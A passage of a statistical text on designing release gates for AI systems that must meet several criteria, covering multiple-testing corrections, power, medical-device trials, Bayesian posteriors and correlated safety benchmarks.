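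The standard remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides α by the number of tests. With ten tests and a target of 5 percent, each test uses a level of 0.5 percent. The chance of at least one error is never more than the sum of the tests' separate error chances, so it stays within 5 percent whether or not the tests are independent.

The next table compares the two rules when every test has a 5 percent false-positive rate and the results are independent. The last column assumes that a good system has an 80 percent chance of passing each test.

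| Number of tests | One pass is enough: chance of wrongly finding a success | All must pass: maximum chance of a false release | All must pass: chance of a false rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 20% |
| 2 | 10% | 5% | 36% |
| 5 | 23% | 5% | 67% |
| 10 | 40% | 5% | 89% |

Applying the Bonferroni correction when every criterion must pass is a mistake. It would lower the maximum false release rate from 5 percent to 0.5 percent, which is stricter than the developer asked for, and raise the number of clean cases needed per criterion from 299 to 528. It would also make false rejections more common.

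### How false rejections grow

Requiring every criterion to pass can block a good assistant, because bad luck on any one test is enough to fail it. Suppose the assistant's true failure rate is 0.1 percent on each of the ten criteria, a tenth of the threshold. As calculated earlier, it passes a single 299-case test 74 percent of the time. If the results are independent, it passes all ten tests with probability 0.74^10, or about 5 percent.

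Longer tests that allow a few failures fix most of this problem. The table below applies the earlier single-criterion plans to all ten criteria.

| Failures allowed per criterion | Cases per criterion | Cases for ten criteria | Chance of passing one test | Chance of passing all ten, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 2,990 | 74.1% | 5% |
| 1 | 473 | 4,730 | 91.8% | 42% |
| 2 | 628 | 6,280 | 97.4% | 77% |
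| 3 | 773 | 7,730 | 99.2% | 92% |

Running about 2.6 times as many cases raises the chance of release from 5 percent to 92 percent. The total number of cases is smaller if one set of prompts can be used to test several criteria.

A test's *power* is the chance that a good system passes it. To plan for all K criteria at once, the developer chooses an acceptable overall false rejection rate β and gives each test a power of at least 1 − β/K. The developer rejects a good system only if it fails at least one test, and the chance of that is at most the sum of the chances of failing each one, which is at most β. For ten criteria and an overall power of 80 percent, each test needs a power of 98 percent. If the tests are known to be independent, the exact requirement is the tenth root of 0.8, or 97.8 percent, which is only slightly lower.

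The shares can be unequal, as long as they add up to no more than β. For example, if β is 20 percent and one of ten criteria needs expensive grading by experts, the developer can accept a 10 percent false rejection rate on that test and divide the other 10 percent among the remaining nine.

Power has to be calculated for a particular true failure rate. An assistant that fails 0.5 percent of the time on each criterion also meets all ten criteria, but it would pass all ten of the 773-case tests only about once in 2,400 attempts. It needs about 1,900 cases to have an 80 percent chance of passing a single criterion, and roughly 3,900 cases per criterion to have the same chance of passing all ten.

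The sample size needed per criterion grows slowly as criteria are added. When measurement errors are roughly normal, the sample needed for one test is proportional to (z_α + z_β)², where z_α and z_β are the upper standard normal quantiles for the false release and false rejection rates. With a 5 percent false release rate and overall power held at 80 percent, going from one criterion to ten multiplies the sample per criterion by 2.2, and going from one to 100 multiplies it by 3.3.

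A more sophisticated gate would not necessarily produce fewer false rejections. Berger used a 1952 theorem by Erich Lehmann to show that, under certain conditions, the all-must-pass rule has the fewest false rejections of any gate with the same limit on false releases. The comparison includes only gates in which a better result never turns a release into a hold, but developers would seem to have little reason to want any other kind. The theorem assumes continuous measurements, so it applies only approximately to counts of failures.

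### Spotify's release rule

Spotify, the music streaming company, uses both kinds of rule in a single gate. It tests changes to its app by giving them to a random group of users and comparing that group with users who have the old version. Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, describe how the company turns the results into a recommendation to release the change or not. The basic rule has two conditions:

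- At least one *success metric*, such as minutes of music played, must be significantly better.
- Every *guardrail metric*, such as minutes of podcasts played, must be shown not to have fallen by more than a set margin.

Only one of the S success metrics has to improve, so each is tested at α/S. All the guardrails must pass, so each is tested at the full α. For power, the success metrics together count as one requirement and each of the G guardrails as another, so each test needs a power of 1 − β/(G + 1). The three statisticians found no discussion of this power correction in earlier work on online experiments. Without it, ten independent guardrails with a power of 80 percent each would all pass less than 11 percent of the time, even if the change did no harm.

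Spotify's full rule adds two checks that can only block a release. One tests for significant deterioration in any metric, and the other for faults in the experiment itself, such as groups of unexpected sizes. These checks cannot raise the false release rate, but a false alarm can stop a good change. Spotify therefore limits their combined false alarm rate to a value a, and reduces the false rejection rate allowed for each main test to (β − a) / ((1 − a)(G + 1)). With five guardrails (G = 5), β at 20 percent and a at 5 percent, each main test needs a power of 97.4 percent instead of 80 percent.

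Schultzberg and colleagues tested the full rule on simulated experiments with five success metrics and five guardrails, repeating each setting 100,000 times. When the change was truly good and the metrics were independent, the uncorrected design led to release in 25.5 percent of trials. Correcting only the significance levels raised this to 32.3 percent, and correcting the power as well raised it to 85.9 percent, above the 80 percent target. When all the metrics were almost perfectly correlated, good changes were released in 61.8 percent of trials with the uncorrected design and 95.2 percent with the full correction. The correction has to be large enough for the least favourable case, so it gives more power than necessary in the others.

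The simulations also show why the success metrics need their own correction. In one setting, the change improved no success metric and harmed no guardrail. Under the uncorrected design, it was still released 11.3 percent of the time, over twice the intended 5 percent. The full correction reduced this to 4.5 percent.

### Can a guardrail error cause a wrong release?

*Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner* (Schultzberg, 2026), a later paper from Spotify, examines how the rule works on 1,296 real experiments, which contained 1,840 comparisons between a change and the existing version. The median experiment had two success metrics and four guardrails. With no correction, 32.3 percent of the comparisons led to a release. A Bonferroni correction for the success metrics alone reduced this to 23.1 percent, and one that also included the guardrails reduced it to 22.7 percent.

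Counting the guardrails by mistake therefore made little difference to Spotify's release rate under Bonferroni. It made more difference under Holm's method, which relaxes the standard for later tests once the strongest result has passed. The release rate under Holm's method was 27.7 percent when only success metrics counted, but only about half a percentage point higher than under Bonferroni when guardrails counted as well. We can't tell from these rates which releases were right, because nobody knows the true effects of the changes.

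Schultzberg argues that guardrails need no correction because errors on them cannot cause wrong releases. A harmful change that wrongly passes a guardrail still needs a significant result on a success metric to be released. If that result is a false positive, the error came from the success metric. If it is real, the change improves something, "so shipping is actually correct".

The last step is wrong. Suppose a change really increases music listening but reduces podcast listening by exactly the margin that the company has decided not to accept. In a large experiment, the success metric will pass almost every time, and the podcast guardrail will pass 5 percent of the time. If the other guardrails are healthy, the company will therefore release the change about 5 percent of the time, even though it should hold the change under its own rule. The 2024 paper defines the error this way too, counting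 a change as unacceptable if it improves no success metric or harms any guardrail.

Some of the experiments in the 2026 analysis are "rollouts", which teams at Spotify use when they already intend to release a change and only want to check that nothing goes wrong. A rollout has guardrails but no success metrics, and the change goes ahead if every guardrail passes. A rollout can therefore lead to a wrong release only if the change harms a guardrail metric that still passes its test.

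The advice to leave guardrails uncorrected is still right, for the reason Berger gave. A change that harms a guardrail has to pass that guardrail's own test, which happens at most 5 percent of the time, however many other guardrails there are. That risk may be acceptable for podcast listening, but a developer may want a much lower one for a guardrail on help with making weapons, and can set a stricter level for that test alone. Reducing the false release rate for one criterion from 5 percent to 1 percent takes 459 clean cases instead of 299.

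### The IDx-DR trial

IDx-DR is a medical AI system that had to pass two tests at once. It examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, and reports a result without a doctor reading the images. In 2018 it became the first autonomous diagnostic AI system that the FDA authorised in any field of medicine. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports the trial behind that decision. IDx, the system's maker, funded the trial, and the FDA advised on its design.

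The two criteria were sensitivity, the share of patients with the disease whom the system detects, and specificity, the share of patients without it whom the system clears. A system that reported disease in everyone would have 100 percent sensitivity but zero specificity. To succeed, the trial had to show both that sensitivity was above 75 percent and that specificity was above 77.5 percent, with each tested at a one-sided error rate of 2.5 percent. By Berger's theorem, a system whose true sensitivity or specificity was not above its threshold had at most a 2.5 percent chance of passing both tests.

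To size the trial, the researchers assumed a true sensitivity of 85 percent and a true specificity of 82.5 percent. They planned for 149 patients with the disease and 682 without it, to give each test a power of at least 85 percent. The usual normal-approximation formula gives a power of 85 percent for the sensitivity test and 90 percent for the specificity test. The two tests use different patients, so their results are close to independent. If the system performed as well as the researchers assumed, it had about a 76.5 percent chance of passing both tests, so the trial had nearly a one-in-four chance of failing.

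The trial enrolled 900 people at ten primary care sites, and 819 of them had fully analysable results. IDx-DR detected the disease in 173 of the 198 patients who had it and gave a negative result for 556 of the 621 who did not. The main analysis used a statistical model, partly because the trial had recruited extra patients with high blood sugar to find enough cases. The model's estimates were 87.2 percent for sensitivity (95 percent interval 81.8 to 91.2) and 90.7 percent for specificity (95 percent interval 88.3 to 92.7). The lower end of each two-sided interval is a one-sided 97.5 percent bound, and both were well above the required values.

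The paper also describes the sensitivity result as exceeding 85 percent, which is true of the score, but the lower bound is 81.8 percent. At 97.5 percent confidence, the trial supports the claim that sensitivity is above 75 percent and would support a claim of above 81 percent, but not one of above 85 percent.

Missing results could have made the system look better than it was. Forty patients had no completed reference diagnosis, so Abràmoff and colleagues recalculated the scores as if the system had been wrong about all of them. Sensitivity fell to 80.7 percent, with a lower bound of 76.7 percent, and specificity fell to 89.8 percent, with a lower bound of 85.9 percent. The system still passed both tests, but it passed the sensitivity test only narrowly.

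### A more recent device

AEYE-DS, from AEYE Health, screens for the same disease using one photograph of each eye. Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026) report three studies of it in *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*. The performance goals were 82 percent for sensitivity and 87 percent for specificity, both higher than those IDx-DR had to beat.

| Study | Sensitivity (95% interval) | Specificity (95% interval) | Both lower ends above 82% and 87%? |
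|---|---|---|---|
| AEYE-1, desktop camera | 93% (83–97%) | 91% (88–94%) | Yes |
| AEYE-2, handheld camera | 92% (79–97%) | 94% (90–96%) | No |
| AEYE-3, handheld camera | 93% (80–97%) | 89% (85–92%) | No |

All six scores exceed the goals, and Dvey-Aharon and colleagues conclude that the device met them. Under the stricter rule that each lower bound must exceed its goal, only the desktop study passes. AEYE-2 fails on sensitivity, and AEYE-3 fails on both measures.

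FDA nevertheless cleared the handheld version in April 2024. FDA's summary (2024) gives the same intervals, along with evidence on image quality, repeatability and ease of use. The legal basis for the clearance was the handheld version's substantial equivalence to the desktop version already on the market. A rule requiring the lower bounds to exceed 82 and 87 percent, respectively, would have prevented the clearance.

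Such a rule would also hold back many good devices at this sample size. The percentages reported for the desktop study imply that the device detected 53 of 57 patients with the disease and correctly cleared 370 of 405 without it. If it had missed one more patient, the lower bound on sensitivity would have been 81.1 percent, below the goal. A device whose true sensitivity and specificity equalled the desktop study's scores would have about a 63 percent chance of passing the sensitivity test and an 80 percent chance of passing the specificity test, so it would pass both only about half the time.

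## The probability that all criteria are really met

Berger's theorem limits how often the gate releases an unacceptable assistant. A developer whose assistant has just passed all ten tests may want to claim more, either that all ten published upper confidence bounds are true or that this particular assistant meets all ten criteria. The figure of about 60 percent can describe either claim, but for different reasons. It doesn't contradict the 5 percent limit on false release in either case.

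### Ten bounds at once

*Simultaneous confidence* is the confidence that several separately stated bounds are all true at once. Suppose bound k has a probability of at most γ_k of being false. The chance that at least one bound is false cannot exceed the sum of the separate chances, so

P(all K bounds are true) ≥ 1 − (γ₁ + γ₂ + … + γ_K).

If ten bounds each have 95 percent confidence, their 5 percent error probabilities add up to 50 percent, so the developer can guarantee only 50 percent confidence that all ten are true. The actual figure is that low only if no two bounds are ever false in the same round of testing. It is about 60 percent if the bounds are independent, and 95 percent if they are always true or false together.

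The Bonferroni correction uses this inequality to set the error rate of each bound. To have 95 percent simultaneous confidence in K bounds, the developer gives each one an error rate of 5/K percent, which for ten bounds means 99.5 percent confidence in each. The Šidák correction assumes independence and solves c^K = 0.95 for the confidence level c of each bound, which is 99.49 percent for ten bounds. The table shows how many clean cases each criterion then needs for its bound to fall below 1 percent.

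| Number of criteria | Simultaneous confidence of 95% bounds: worst case | If independent | Clean cases per criterion for 95% simultaneous confidence: Bonferroni | Šidák |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% | 299 | 299 |
| 2 | 90% | 90% | 368 | 366 |
| 5 | 75% | 77% | 459 | 457 |
| 10 | 50% | 60% | 528 | 525 |
| 20 | 0% | 36% | 597 | 594 |

Šidák's method needs only three fewer cases than the 528 Bonferroni requires, which hardly justifies an assumption that may be false. *Certified Domain Consistency for Multi-Domain Retrieval* (2026), a study of document search, compared the two corrections on exact binomial bounds. Switching from Bonferroni to Šidák changed one certified figure only from 0.709 to 0.693, and the study kept Bonferroni because it is valid however the errors are related.

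The ten error rates can differ. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proves the same guarantee for any division of the total error, provided that the tester fixes the shares and sample sizes before testing. The guarantee holds even if the test runs for different objectives overlap. If experts have to grade one of the ten criteria by hand, the developer could allow that criterion's bound an error rate of 2.75 percent and the other nine 0.25 percent each. The hand-graded criterion would then need 358 clean cases and the others 597 each.

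Simultaneous confidence is useful when people will pick individual bounds after seeing the results. *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias* (2026) uses it to audit how much a system can reveal about the people in its data. The auditor computes a bound at each of several cut-offs and reports the most favourable one. That choice makes an ordinary 95 percent bound unreliable, but a Bonferroni-corrected bound remains reliable if the auditor listed the cut-offs in advance. A customer who reads ten published bounds and quotes the most reassuring one makes the same kind of choice.

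How much the correction matters in practice depends on the number of statements. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) limits a language model's error rate in each group of questions by letting the model decline to answer. With five limits to keep, there were no violations in 500 trials, with or without the correction. On an exam benchmark with 57 subjects, dropping the correction raised the violation rate from 0.6 to 14 percent. (The model was answering fewer than 2 percent of the questions by then, so neither version was of much practical use.)

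### False bounds and false releases

A confidence bound can be false without causing a false release. Suppose the release criterion is a failure rate of at most 1 percent, and a tester who finds no failures in 1,000 cases states that the assistant's rate is at most 0.3 percent. If the true rate is 0.4 percent, the statement is false, but the assistant still meets the criterion. This counts as an error under simultaneous confidence, even though the decision to release was right.

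Even when a false bound hides a missed criterion, the other tests can still stop the release. Suppose an assistant fails 1 percent of the time on each of the ten criteria. With 299 independent cases per criterion, there is about a 40 percent chance that at least one test finds no failures and produces a false bound. But the gate, as calculated earlier, releases this assistant only about once in 11 trillion attempts.

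Yildirim and Skarga-Bandurova (2026), in *Class-Conditional Conformal Triage for ICAO Face-Image Compliance under Class Imbalance*, worked with software that checks passport photographs against 14 criteria, such as open eyes and no sunglasses. For each criterion, they had the software list the verdicts it could not rule out ("compliant", "violation" or both). They set it so that each list would include the correct verdict about 90 percent of the time. All 14 lists included the correct verdict for only 27 percent of the photographs, close to the 23 percent expected if the errors were independent.

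A Bonferroni correction raised each target to 99.3 percent and the joint figure to 91 percent. But it also left at least 96 percent of the photographs with an unclear verdict on some criterion, so they needed a retake. Every photograph needed one in the version that calibrates violations separately. At the 99.3 percent level, that version needs at least 139 example violations per criterion, and even the criterion with the most examples usually had too few.

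Yildirim and Skarga-Bandurova point out that wrongful acceptance needs no such correction, for the same reason as in Berger's theorem. The software accepts a photograph only if "compliant" is the only verdict left on all 14 criteria, and calibrating violations separately keeps the chance of wrongly ruling out any one violation to about 10 percent. The experiment could not test this limit properly, because the software accepted none of the 994 test photographs, including 69 that met all 14 criteria.

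### The probability for one particular assistant

As the earlier example of 1,000 candidates showed, the limit on false release does not determine how many of the released assistants are bad. *CIVeX* (2026), which describes a checker for actions proposed by AI agents, makes the same distinction about its own guarantee. The checker runs an action only if it looks safe under every causal model considered. The guarantee limits the chance that an action is both harmful and carried out, but the share of harmful actions among those carried out could exceed that limit.

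The developer needs a prior distribution to find the probability that a particular assistant meets its criteria. A flat prior treats every failure rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally plausible. After n clean cases, the posterior probability that the rate is below 1 percent is 1 − 0.99^(n + 1), which is 0.951 for 299 cases. If the ten failure rates are independent under the prior and the tests are also independent, the posterior probability that all ten criteria are met is 0.951^10, or about 60 percent. Raising this joint probability to 95 percent requires 524 clean cases per criterion.

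This 60 percent is nearly the same as the simultaneous confidence of ten independent bounds, but only because the prior is flat. A flat prior gives each criterion only a 1 percent chance of being met before testing, so the chance that all ten independent criteria are met is 1 in 10^20. The ten clean tests raise that chance to 60 percent. This is consistent with a gate that rarely passes bad assistants, because the tests were strong evidence and the developer began with an extremely pessimistic belief.

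Most of the remaining doubt is about whether some failure rates are slightly above the limit. The same calculation gives a 98 percent probability that all ten failure rates are below 2 percent.

Other priors give very different answers from the same results. The table assumes ten clean tests of 299 cases each.

| Belief before the tests | Posterior probability that all ten criteria are met |
|---|---|
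| Flat prior on each rate, all independent | 60% |
| The same, plus 299 clean cases per criterion from an earlier version, counted at half weight | 90% |
| The same, with the earlier cases counted in full | 98% |
| 10% chance that all ten rates are 0.1%; otherwise one of them is 1% | 62% |
| 50% chance that all ten rates are 0.1%; otherwise one of them is 1% | 94% |
| All ten criteria share one failure rate, with a flat prior | Over 99.99% |

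Counting the earlier version's results in full assumes that the new version behaves no worse, which is part of what the tests are meant to check. The two rows with a 10 or 50 percent chance are based on an initial belief about the assistant as a whole, which a developer might form after seeing how many similar candidates turned out well.

Reliability engineers have faced this problem with rockets, which Philipson (2008) treats as systems that fail if any one part fails in *The “Bayesian Anomaly” and Its Practical Mitigation*. An engineer can update a prior for each part and then combine the results, or combine the priors first and then update the prior for the whole rocket. Philipson found that the two methods can give different failure probabilities from the same priors and the same experience, and called this a fundamental logical problem. Other researchers attribute the difference to information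 lost when results are combined, not to Bayesian methods. An AI developer still has to decide whether the prior describes each criterion or the whole assistant, because a prior that looks harmless for one criterion can have absurd implications when it is applied to each of ten.

The assumption that the failure rates are independent matters even more. Under independent flat priors, the probability of ten clean tests is 1 in 300^10, or about 1 in 6 × 10^24, which is so low that almost any other explanation would fit the results better. If the developer had allowed even a one-in-a-million chance that all ten criteria share a single failure rate, the clean tests would make that explanation nearly certain, and the posterior probability of meeting all ten criteria would exceed 99.99 percent. A real assistant is unlikely to have ten identical rates, but good training may well lower many of them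 together. The calculation also leaves out the possibility that the grader misses every failure, which would produce ten clean tests too.

If each of ten criteria has a 95.1 percent posterior probability of being met, and we assume nothing about how the criteria are related, the probability that all ten are met could be anywhere from 51 to 95.1 percent. The lower end comes from the same inequality as the Bonferroni correction.

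Some Bayesian release rules check the criteria one at a time, without computing the probability that all of them are met. Kavelaars, Mulder and Kaptein (2019), in *Decision-making with multiple correlated binary outcomes in clinical trials*, describe an "All rule" for a treatment that has to be better on every outcome. It finds the posterior probability of improvement on each outcome and compares the smallest with a cut-off. With a prior that adds almost no information, this works like a set of ordinary one-sided tests, so Berger's limit applies. Kavelaars and colleagues note that the probability of improvement on all the outcomes is lower than on any one of them. *Bivariate Prior Specification for Bayesian Decision Making in Early Phase Clinical Trials* (2026) instead requires the joint probability that a treatment is better on both of two outcomes to exceed a cut-off.

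The two approaches can lead to opposite decisions. For the assistant with ten clean tests and independent flat priors, the smallest separate probability is 95.1 percent and the joint probability is 60 percent. With a cut-off of 95 percent, the assistant would be released if the criteria were judged separately but not if they were judged jointly. A policy that requires only "95 percent posterior probability on all criteria" doesn't specify which approach to use.

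### Total risk in chemical testing

Chemists routinely calculate the probability that a product which passed every test still misses one of its limits. The *IUPAC/CITAC Guide* (Kuselman, Pennecchi and colleagues, 2020), from two international chemistry bodies, covers materials with several measured quantities. It extends the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology's *Evaluation of measurement data*, which treats a single quantity. The guide calls the risk of a wrong decision about one component a "particular" risk and the risk for the whole material a "total" risk. If each accepted component has an independent 5 percent probability of being outside its limits, the total risk is 10 percent for two components, 14 percent for three and 19 percent for four. For ten it is 40 percent, which matches the assistant's 60 percent chance of meeting every criterion.

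The guide's worked example is industrial alcohol. Drinking alcohol is taxed and industrial alcohol is not, so customs laboratories check that producers have made the industrial kind undrinkable. European rules require three additives, and one batch measured slightly above the minimum for each:

| Additive | Minimum per 100 litres of alcohol | Measured | Probability that the true amount is too low |
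|---|---|---|---|
| Isopropyl alcohol | 3 litres | 3.10 litres | 1.4% |
| Methyl ethyl ketone | 3 litres | 3.10 litres | 4.5% |
| Denatonium benzoate | 1 gram | 1.05 grams | 13.8% |

The batch passes all three tests, and the probability that it really meets all three limits is 0.986 × 0.955 × 0.862, or about 81 percent. The total risk, that it misses at least one limit, is therefore about 19 percent. Most of that risk comes from the denatonium benzoate, which the laboratory measures least precisely relative to its margin. Measuring that additive more precisely would reduce the total risk far more than improving the measurements of the other two.

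The prior affects this example too. Kuselman and colleagues assume that producers usually add 5 to 10 percent more than the minimum. With a prior that favours no particular amount, the total risk for the same batch would be about 31 percent.

Links between the true amounts can have a much larger effect. For a platinum-rhodium alloy, the guide estimates the chance that a batch is both accepted and outside its limits at about 1 in 1.8 million. Treating the components as unrelated would raise the estimate to about 1 in 160. The metals and impurities must add up to 100 percent, so measuring one gives information about the others. The guide offers no general rule, and for a cold medicine with four active ingredients, stronger links could raise or lower the risk for a particular lot, depending on the measured amounts.

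Chemists often have good evidence for their priors. The guide's priors came from 100 earlier batches of the alloy and 105 earlier lots of the medicine. A later review, *Advanced methods for assessment of risks of false decisions in analytical chemistry* (Kuselman, Pennecchi and colleagues, 2025), recommends such records when they come from the same material and the same factory. Where no suitable data exist, it relies on theoretical knowledge and common sense. An AI developer usually lacks suitable data, because it has only a few earlier versions and they differ from the new one in training, tools and users.

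### Which figure to ask for

For the release rule, a decision-maker should ask for the limit on false release, because it describes the release decision and needs no prior. An accurate statement would be: "If this assistant missed any of the ten criteria, it would have had at most a 5 percent chance of passing."

Simultaneous confidence is the figure to request if other people will rely on the ten bounds separately, for example because the developer publishes them or uses them in a later risk calculation.

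Someone weighing the expected harm from this particular assistant needs the posterior probability that it meets every criterion. The developer should report that probability along with the prior, and recalculate it with a less favourable prior. If the probability falls from 98 to 60 percent, the decision depends mainly on what people believed before the tests, and more testing may be the only way to settle it.

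A cautious developer could require 528 clean cases on every criterion, which gives 95 percent simultaneous confidence and, with independent flat priors, a posterior probability of just over 95 percent. But an assistant with a true failure rate of 0.1 percent on each criterion would pass all ten tests only 0.5 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent for 299-case tests. Allowing up to three failures per criterion, at about 1,100 cases each, raises that chance to about 77 percent. If the developer only needs to limit the probability of a false release, the 773-case tests described earlier are enough, and the same assistant would pass all ten 92 percent of the time.

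## Correlated tests and partial-pass rules

In the gates described so far, each test covers a different requirement. Developers also run several tests of the same requirement, because no single test is reliable. For example, they may use five sets of harmful prompts to test whether an assistant refuses to help with crime. If a good assistant fails one of the five, the test may be wrong, so the developer might prefer a *partial-pass rule*, which allows release if the assistant passes at least a fixed number of the tests.

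Berger's theorem still applies to a gate that requires every pass, but it gives little protection here. If each test passes a bad assistant 30 percent of the time, the theorem guarantees only that the gate releases it at most 30 percent of the time. The gate's usefulness depends on the correlation between the tests. With ten tests, the gate releases a bad assistant about 1 time in 170,000 if the tests make independent mistakes, and 30 percent of the time if they always make the same mistakes.

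### A model of tests that err together

Pollanen (2026), in *The Price of Correlated Tests*, models a developer who has many candidates, such as the checkpoints (saved versions) from a training run. Each candidate is either good or bad with respect to one requirement, and it takes k imperfect tests of that requirement. The gate releases every candidate that passes at least r of the k tests, so r = k is the all-must-pass rule. Two error rates describe each test:

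- The *miss rate* p is the probability that a bad candidate passes the test.
- The *false-alarm rate* η is the probability that a good candidate fails it.

A hidden, or latent, factor makes the tests err together. Each candidate has one value θ, drawn from a standard normal distribution, that affects all its tests. Each test also adds its own independent noise ε, so the candidate's score on a test is

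√ρ · θ + √(1 − ρ) · ε.

The candidate passes if this score is above a cut-off. Pollanen sets the cut-off separately for good and bad candidates to match the two error rates. A bad candidate with a high θ has a flaw that the tests as a group tend to miss. The *latent correlation* ρ is the correlation between the scores on two tests among candidates of the same class. With a miss rate of 30 percent, a bad candidate that has passed one test has a 30 percent chance of passing the next if ρ is 0, 43 percent if it is 0.3 and 52 percent if it is 0.5.

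For a fixed θ the tests are independent, so the number of passes follows a binomial distribution. Averaging over θ gives the probability q that the gate releases a bad candidate and the probability σ that it releases a good one. If there are Ω bad candidates for every good one, the *precision* of the gate, meaning the share of released candidates that are good, is

precision = σ / (σ + Ωq).

In the earlier example with 900 bad candidates and 100 good ones, Ω is 9 and precision is two thirds. For a developer with a single candidate, Ω is the prior odds that it is bad, and precision is the posterior probability that it is good, given that it passed.

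### The number of tests needed for 99 percent precision

In Pollanen's main example, the miss rate is 0.3, the false-alarm rate is 0.05 and there are 100 bad candidates for every good one. To reach 99 percent precision, the gate must release bad candidates at about one ten-thousandth the rate of good ones.

If the tests are independent, each pass multiplies the odds that a candidate is good by 0.95/0.3, or about 3.17. The odds start at 1 to 100 and have to reach 99 to 1, which is a 9,900-fold increase. Eight passes multiply them by about 10,100, which is enough. Reaching the same odds takes far more tests when they are correlated, because a bad candidate that has passed several is likely to pass the next one too.

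| Latent correlation | Tests needed for 90% precision | Good candidates kept | Tests needed for 99% precision | Good candidates kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 74% | 8 | 66% |
| 0.1 | 9 | 66% | 13 | 56% |
| 0.2 | 13 | 60% | 26 | 43% |
| 0.3 | 25 | 51% | 74 | 30% |
| 0.4 | 63 | 41% | 377 | 18% |
| 0.5 | 272 | 32% | 5,182 | 10% |

The table is for a gate that requires candidates to pass every test. Pollanen proves that as the number of tests grows, such a gate's precision approaches 100 percent and the share of good candidates that pass approaches zero.

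These are calculations from the model, not measurements of real gates. They assume all the tests have the same error rates and that one factor accounts for all the correlation. Pollanen acknowledges that real tests may share several partly separate weaknesses, for instance because some use the same data.

### Allowing some failures

A partial-pass rule works very well if the tests are independent. Over a long series of tests, bad candidates then pass about 30 percent and good ones about 95 percent, so any pass mark in between will separate them. The next table gives the lowest pass mark that reaches 99 percent precision in the same example and, in brackets, the share of good candidates that meet it.

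| Latent correlation | 10 tests | 20 tests | 40 tests | 80 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 (60%) | 15 (over 99%) | 24 (over 99%) | 41 (over 99%) |
| 0.1 | None | 19 (74%) | 34 (97%) | 64 (99%) |
| 0.3 | None | None | None | 80 (28%) |
| 0.5 | None | None | None | None |

At a correlation of 0.3, the release rule cannot allow a single failure, even with 80 tests. About one bad candidate in 44 has a flaw so well hidden that the candidate has at least a 75 percent chance of passing each test. With 100 bad candidates for every good one, there are more than two such candidates per good one, and only a very high pass mark will reject them.

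Adding tests averages out the independent noise but not the shared factor. In this model, even with unlimited tests and the best pass mark, a gate with 99 percent precision would keep at most about 54 percent of good candidates at a correlation of 0.3, and about 13 percent at 0.5. To keep more of them at the same precision, the developer needs tests whose errors are less correlated.

When the correlation is the same for good and bad candidates, Pollanen proves that raising the pass mark always raises precision. A team that looks only at precision will therefore always require every pass, even when this gains almost nothing. With 20 independent tests, requiring 17 passes keeps 98 percent of good candidates, while requiring all 20 keeps only 36 percent, and both give a precision above 99.9 percent. Pollanen recommends the lowest pass mark that meets the precision target, since it keeps the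 most good candidates. If no pass mark meets the target, the team should say so rather than default to the strictest one.

A partial-pass rule is safe only for combining several tests of the same requirement. If the assistant had to meet only nine of its ten mandatory requirements, it could invent sources in half its answers and still be released. Pollanen puts mandatory requirements in separate checks that must all pass.

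### Choosing among 500 checkpoints

Pollanen's worked case shows what happens when a team guesses the correlation wrongly. The team has 500 checkpoints and expects 10 of them (2 percent) to be good and 490 to be bad. It runs 12 tests with the same error rates as before and assumes a latent correlation of 0.2.

| Passes required | Good kept, correlation 0.2 | Precision | Expected bad releases | Good kept, correlation 0.4 | Precision | Expected bad releases |
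|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 12 | 95% | 0.569 | 7.2 | 93% | 0.265 | 25.7 |
| 11 of 12 | 86% | 0.792 | 2.3 | 86% | 0.402 | 12.8 |
| 12 of 12 | 62% | 0.937 | 0.4 | 69% | 0.616 | 4.3 |

No gate reaches a precision of 0.99, even if the team is right about the correlation. Requiring all 12 passes gives 0.937, and the team has to decide openly whether that is good enough. If the correlation is really 0.4, the same gate has a precision of only 0.616 and releases about ten times as many bad checkpoints. A team that assumed independent tests would have calculated 0.99995.

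The wrong guess lowers precision by 0.32, about twice the 0.15 lost by relaxing the gate from 12 passes to 11. It affects the number of tests needed even more. To reach 99 percent precision if every test must pass, the team needs 22 tests at a correlation of 0.2 and 216 at 0.4.

### Measured correlations between safety evaluations

Published correlations between safety benchmarks range from strongly positive to strongly negative. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) compared eight benchmarks on 134 language models. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both test whether a model refuses harmful requests, had a correlation of 0.89. Both had a correlation of about −0.7 with OR-Bench-Hard, which tests whether a model answers harmless requests that look harmful. A single underlying trait explained 47 percent of the variation between models, and three explained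 77 percent.

Because of the negative correlation, a partial-pass rule can approve a model that refuses every request. If a release required passes on three of four tests, and the four were HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, OR-Bench-Hard and a third test of refusal, such a model would pass while failing only OR-Bench-Hard. Refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones are separate requirements, so each needs its own pass mark.

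Benchmarks with the same label may also measure different things. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) compared five harm benchmarks on 13 open models. The benchmarks ranked models similarly on fraud (average correlation 0.84) but not on privacy (0.29). Changing the grading method tended to affect the measured rate of unsafe answers more than changing the prompts did, although the evidence for this was weak.

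Grading can also make unrelated tests give similar results. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks of safety and general ability. Two benchmarks that both used a language model as the grader tended to rank models similarly. Once the analysis accounted for this, benchmarks that claimed to measure the same concept ranked models no more similarly than other benchmarks did. A developer who runs five prompt sets through one grader may therefore have fewer than five independent pieces of evidence.

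Correlations based on a few models are unreliable. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) found a correlation of −0.64 between two tests of AI agents in a group of seven models, which looked like a trade-off between two kinds of safety. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When they repeatedly drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

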